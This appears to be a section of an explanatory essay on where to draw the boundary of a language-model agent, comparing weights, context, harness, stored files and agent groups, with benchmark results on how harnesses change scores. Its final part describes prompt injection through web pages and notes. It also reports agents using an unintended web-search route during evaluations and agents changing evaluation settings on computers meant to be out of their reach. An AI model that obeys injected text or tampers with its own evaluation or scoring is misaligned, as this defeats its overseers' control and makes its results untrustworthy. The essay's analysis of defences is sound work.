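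A language model also differs from a Turing machine in that it acts on its whole context at once rather than on one symbol at a time, as *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) points out. A sentence at the top of a model's context, such as "answer in French", can affect everything the model generates. Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so the same context can lead to different actions. Much of what an agent reads, such as a news site, changes without the agent writing to it.

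Internal states can also be exchanged for symbols in a language-model agent, which has a third place to store information. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers a table in which each cell names another cell, and the task is to follow these links. A system whose context holds only one cell can read the table once and remember all of it in its finite control, if the control has enough states (10! = 3,628,800 for ten cells). A system with a small control can hold the whole table in its context, and one with spare writable cells can store partial results there. Limiting only one of the three therefore doesn't limit the system's memory.

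### Five places to draw the boundary

Researchers draw the boundary of a language-model agent in several places. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, identify the agent's policy with the model's weights and place tools in the environment. This suits their subject, because reinforcement learning adjusts the weights and treats everything else as given. According to Viriyasuthee, the standard model of a language model combines the weights and the context. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, defines an agent as a model with its harness. The boundary can also include an agent's stored files, or a group of agents that work together.

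| What the agent includes | Influence | Memory | Integrity | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | fails: it can write text but not change its weights | fails: nothing carries over between calls | passes: nothing in a normal run alters the weights | passes: text goes in and text comes out |
| Weights and context | partly passes: it can add text but seldom remove any | passes until the harness drops something | fails: the harness can cut or rewrite the context | fails: the cuts do not arrive as observations |
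| Weights, context and harness | partly passes: it can call tools but usually not change the harness | passes within a task | passes if nothing outside can alter the harness | passes on the same condition |
| All of these and stored files | mostly passes: it can write and delete its own files | passes from one task to the next | fails if anyone else can edit the files | fails if anyone else can edit the files |
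| A group of cooperating agents | passes for the group but not for each member | passes, including messages between members | weak: one corrupted member can mislead the rest | passes if outsiders cannot write to shared files |

The weights have the strongest protection, but a boundary around them leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes one agent from another. The same weights may serve thousands of users at once, in separate instances that each have their own instructions and record. Counting all these instances as one agent is the same mistake as counting every program a universal machine runs as one agent.

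The second boundary, which contains the weights and the context, does worst, even though it may seem the most natural. The context is the model's only working memory, but the harness controls what goes into it. When the harness replaces an hour of work with a short summary, something outside this boundary has rewritten the agent's memory, whereas if the boundary included the harness, the agent would have summarized its own notes.

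Whether stored files are part of the agent depends mainly on who else can write to them. A private folder is much like a persistent Turing machine's work tape, which passed all four tests. If a whole company edits the folder, it is more like the short-order cook's kitchen, where other people can change the record.

Drawing the boundary around a group of agents turns messages between members from observations into internal signals. This makes sense if the members share a task and are judged only on their joint result. But it hides how one member's error reaches the others. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents can forward, summarize and store a harmful message until a local failure affects the whole system. Someone investigating such a failure needs the boundaries between members as well as the one around the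 group.

### Moving material across the line

Several designs move things across these boundaries. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) presents CoALA, a framework that treats an agent's memories as part of the agent and divides its actions into internal and external. Internal actions read or write those memories, and external actions affect the world, for example by controlling a robot or using a website.

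A language model generates both internal and external actions as text. Under CoALA, a command to save a file could be an internal action if the file holds the agent's notes and an external one if it is a report for the user, so the distinction depends on what the file is for. Turing's trained machine used its tape through visible actions, but these would be internal under CoALA whenever the machine used the tape as memory.

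*MemGPT* (2023) lets the model manage its own context. It borrows the idea of virtual memory, in which an operating system makes memory appear larger than it is by moving data to and from disk. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes three levels of storage in MemGPT: the context window, a searchable database of all past messages, and an archive of documents and long-term knowledge. For example, a user might mention a nut allergy in March and ask for a recipe in June. The March conversation no longer fits in the window, but the model can call a search function, and the harness then copies the relevant message back into the context.

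This works only if the model searches. If it doesn't, the user gets a recipe with almonds and no error message, because nothing in the context shows that a relevant fact is missing. A Turing machine's head can also miss a square it needs, but the machine's designer wrote the rules that determine where the head goes. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), later systems have developed the comparison with operating systems further, including HiAgent, which organizes its working memory around a task's subgoals.

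Recursive language models, a design from 2025, keep the user's prompt out of the model's context. The harness stores the prompt as a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes short programs to inspect it. Given ten years of meeting minutes and a question about a bridge, the model might write a program that finds every paragraph containing the word "bridge", starts a new model call on each one, and combines the answers. In most systems the prompt is the part of the environment that the model is sure to read, but in this design the model reads only the parts that its programs retrieve.

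Agents can also add to the harness. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model's own abilities, the harness that designers supply, and the code that the agent writes as it works. An agent might write and save a script to convert dates, and the harness might make that script available as a tool from then on. The model's output would then be part of the system that handles its later outputs. Some agents also edit the harness's standing instructions or its program.

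Whether such an agent has modified itself depends on where the boundary is drawn. Its weights have not changed, so it has changed its environment if the agent is only the weights, and itself if the agent includes the harness. In the second case, it can also damage itself. Fu and colleagues list as one of the field's open problems how a harness can keep evolving without getting worse at things it could already do.

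Designers have practical reasons to keep records on disk and use external tools. The context window is limited, and filling it is expensive. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the harness resends the whole record every time, the record reaches 100,000 tokens after 100 steps, but the harness has sent the model 5.05 million in total (1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000). Caching reduces the cost but doesn't enlarge the window, while disk space costs very little. Existing tools such as calculators and search engines are often more reliable than the model at their tasks, and many models can share them.

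Files also allow an agent to learn without changing its weights. If it notes that a certain test fails unless the database is running, it can read the note the next day and avoid the mistake. Putting this lesson into the weights would require further training and would affect everyone who uses them. The note is easy to read, correct and delete, which helps the people in charge of the agent but is also why the note does badly on the integrity test.

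### What a score measures

If the harness does part of the work, changing it should change how well the agent performs. Rodionov tested this in September and October 2026 with an agent built on OpenAI's coding program Codex. One test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive visual puzzles whose rules the player must discover. The score, out of 100, depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs.

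Rodionov compared four versions of the agent:

- The baseline has a general harness, with an instruction to keep working until the task is complete.
- The "stop-and-report" version differs in one instruction, which is to stop and report whenever something is unclear. A simple script answers every report with a reminder of the goal and an instruction to continue, and gives no advice about the task.
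- In the "scripted reset" version, a script also restarts the game after each loss, so the model no longer has to.
- The specialized version has a harness made for ARC-AGI-3, which organizes observations by level and attempt and requires a written description of how the game works. It supplies no extra rules or solutions.

These are the average scores for two OpenAI models, each at two settings for how much reasoning it does:

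| Model and setting | Baseline | Stop-and-report | Scripted reset | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.57 | 34.86 | 45.92 | 53.19 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.45 | 52.36 | 61.44 | 71.11 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.81 | 77.33 | 84.59 | 92.24 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.59 | 90.96 | 93.31 | 97.85 |

The four versions rank in the same order in every row. At the extra-high setting, GPT-5.5 with the specialized harness does about as well as GPT-5.6-sol with the baseline harness, so a better harness made up for an older model, though it used nearly four times as many tokens. The baseline agent already had written instructions on when to restart. The scripted reset, which has a script follow those instructions, closed between 34% and 60% of the gap between the stop-and-report and specialized versions.

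These scores do not show that harnesses matter less as models improve. The specialized version's lead over the baseline falls from about 26 points in the first row to 8 in the last, but by then the baseline was only about 10 points short of a perfect score. The specialized harness removed roughly four-fifths of that shortfall, compared with about a third in the first row.

Each average comes from only two or three runs of the full set of 25 games, and the better versions also used more tokens, so the harness may help partly by making the model do more work. On a second test, using mazes, the stop-and-report version beat the baseline in seven of eight comparisons. On practical command-line tasks, the differences were small, and some favored the baseline. Rodionov also cites Exgentic, an earlier comparison of five models and five agent designs, in which the choice of model explained more of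 the variation than the design did.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, found a similar effect in arithmetic. They proved that a single model with fixed weights and limited numerical precision cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length, while an agent with a memory and simple tools can simulate any Turing machine. They also tested models on 1,300 expressions of 1 to 30 operations each. A model on its own had to answer in one reply. In the agent version, the model chose and calculated one operation at a time, and the harness, which did no arithmetic, replaced that part of the stored expression with the result.

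GLM4.5-air answered 72.9% correctly on its own and 83.4% as an agent. On expressions with 30 operations, the agent version scored 35 percentage points higher with that model, and 18 and 23 points higher with two smaller ones. On short expressions it sometimes did no better or even worse, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. With more steps, GLM4.5-air also broke the required format or ran out of space more often, and these failures rose from 11 to 90.

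A score therefore measures a model together with a harness, a reasoning setting and a budget. Someone who draws the boundary at the weights can still use the score, but has to treat a better harness as an easier environment, as with the can-collecting robot's navigation software. Comparing two models or two harnesses requires keeping the other component the same.

Even that does not always allow the credit to be divided between the model and the rest of the agent. In Rodionov's mazes, the baseline agent at the extra-high setting scored 63.32 with GPT-5.5 and 60.35 with GPT-5.6-sol. When the agent first worked through seven tutorial mazes, GPT-5.5 scored 58.35 and GPT-5.6-sol scored 62.62. Which model scored higher therefore depended on what the agent did beforehand, so neither model contributed a fixed number of points.

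### Instructions and data in one channel

A language model receives its designers' instructions, the user's request, the contents of a web page and its own notes as tokens in one context, and processes them all with the same weights. A universal machine's tape also holds both rules and data, but the machine has a table that determines which squares hold which, whereas a language model has no such table.

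Text that should only be data can act as part of a language-model agent's control. If an agent reads a web page containing a sentence phrased as an instruction, that sentence may change what the agent does next. Jing and colleagues describe this as a failure to keep low-authority content separate from higher-authority content. A harness can label each piece of text with its source, and training can make a model favour some sources over others, but a learned preference is not a barrier the way a Turing machine's fixed table is.

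The separation test doesn't detect the problem, because the sentence arrives through the interface like any other observation. This resembles what Turing called "paper interference". Integrity fails, and the failure can last. If the agent copies the sentence into its notes, it may read it again in later tasks, long after the sentence is gone from the page.

Jing and colleagues favour defences built into the system's structure over instructions in the prompt. For example, the harness can limit which tools are available while the agent handles text from strangers, or hold back an action until a person or another program has checked it. These defences restrict what the agent can do if the model responds to the wrong text.

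Evaluations also require their designers to know where the environment ends, which is harder than it sounds. Rodionov turned off web search for the agents and restricted their network connections, but a second route to web search remained open. Logs showed that agents tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 task runs, and Rodionov discarded all five test batches containing those runs. The boundary matters most around the scoring, because an agent that can alter its own scoring has something like a delusion box. In July 2026, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, five agents changed evaluation settings on the company's own research computers, which were supposed to be out of their reach.
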